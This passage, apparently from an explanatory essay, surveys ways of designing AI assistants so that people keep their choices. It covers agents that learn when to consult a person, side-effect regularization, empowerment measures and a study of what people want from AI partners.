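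A machine could instead ask the person about only some decisions. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Blueprint for Keeping Humans in Control of AI* describes research by William Overman and Mohsen Bayati of Stanford in which an agent learns when to check in with a person and when to act alone. They design the interaction so that the agent's pursuit of independence never leaves the person worse off. With fewer questions, people could give each one more attention, but the machine would be choosing which decisions they see.

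Other designs give the machine a reason to keep the person's options open. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) studies an assistant that must start acting before it knows the goal, which the person states later in a single message. The best policy balances the reward the assistant expects now against how well it could still serve a range of possible goals. Suppose a passenger will name one of two restaurants a few minutes into the trip, and the car thinks the first is 60% likely. Driving straight towards the first takes 10 minutes if the guess is right and 18 if it is wrong, or 13.2 on average. Heading for a junction between the two takes 11 minutes if the passenger names the first and 12 if they name the second, or 11.4 on average, and it keeps both restaurants easy to reach until the passenger chooses.

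*Empowerment* goes further and rewards the machine for the options the person has, without any list of goals. It measures how much information the person's actions give about the resulting state. If each action has only one possible outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the person can reach, so four reachable destinations give 2 bits and two give 1. Yuqing Du, Stas Tiomkin and colleagues used it to train assistants in *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment* (2020). A car that maximizes empowerment would keep the doughnut shop within reach. Sugden might approve, because he has argued for judging policies by the opportunities they give people, but a passenger who had asked for help resisting doughnuts would like it less.

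In its basic form, empowerment also does not account for effort. All three people in the ten-trip example can reach the same routes by overriding, so they score the same, although one of them gets their own route every time and another never does. To reflect this difference, the measure would have to leave out options that take more effort than they are worth to the person.

Some evidence suggests that people care about having a real part in the work. In *Human–AI collaboration*, participants did a decision-making task alongside various AI partners. A partner's productivity did not strongly predict how much people liked it. They preferred partners that let them contribute meaningfully and took account of their goals, and they disliked falling behind the AI more than getting ahead of it. A designer who compared these partners only by productivity could choose one that people would rather not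 work with.
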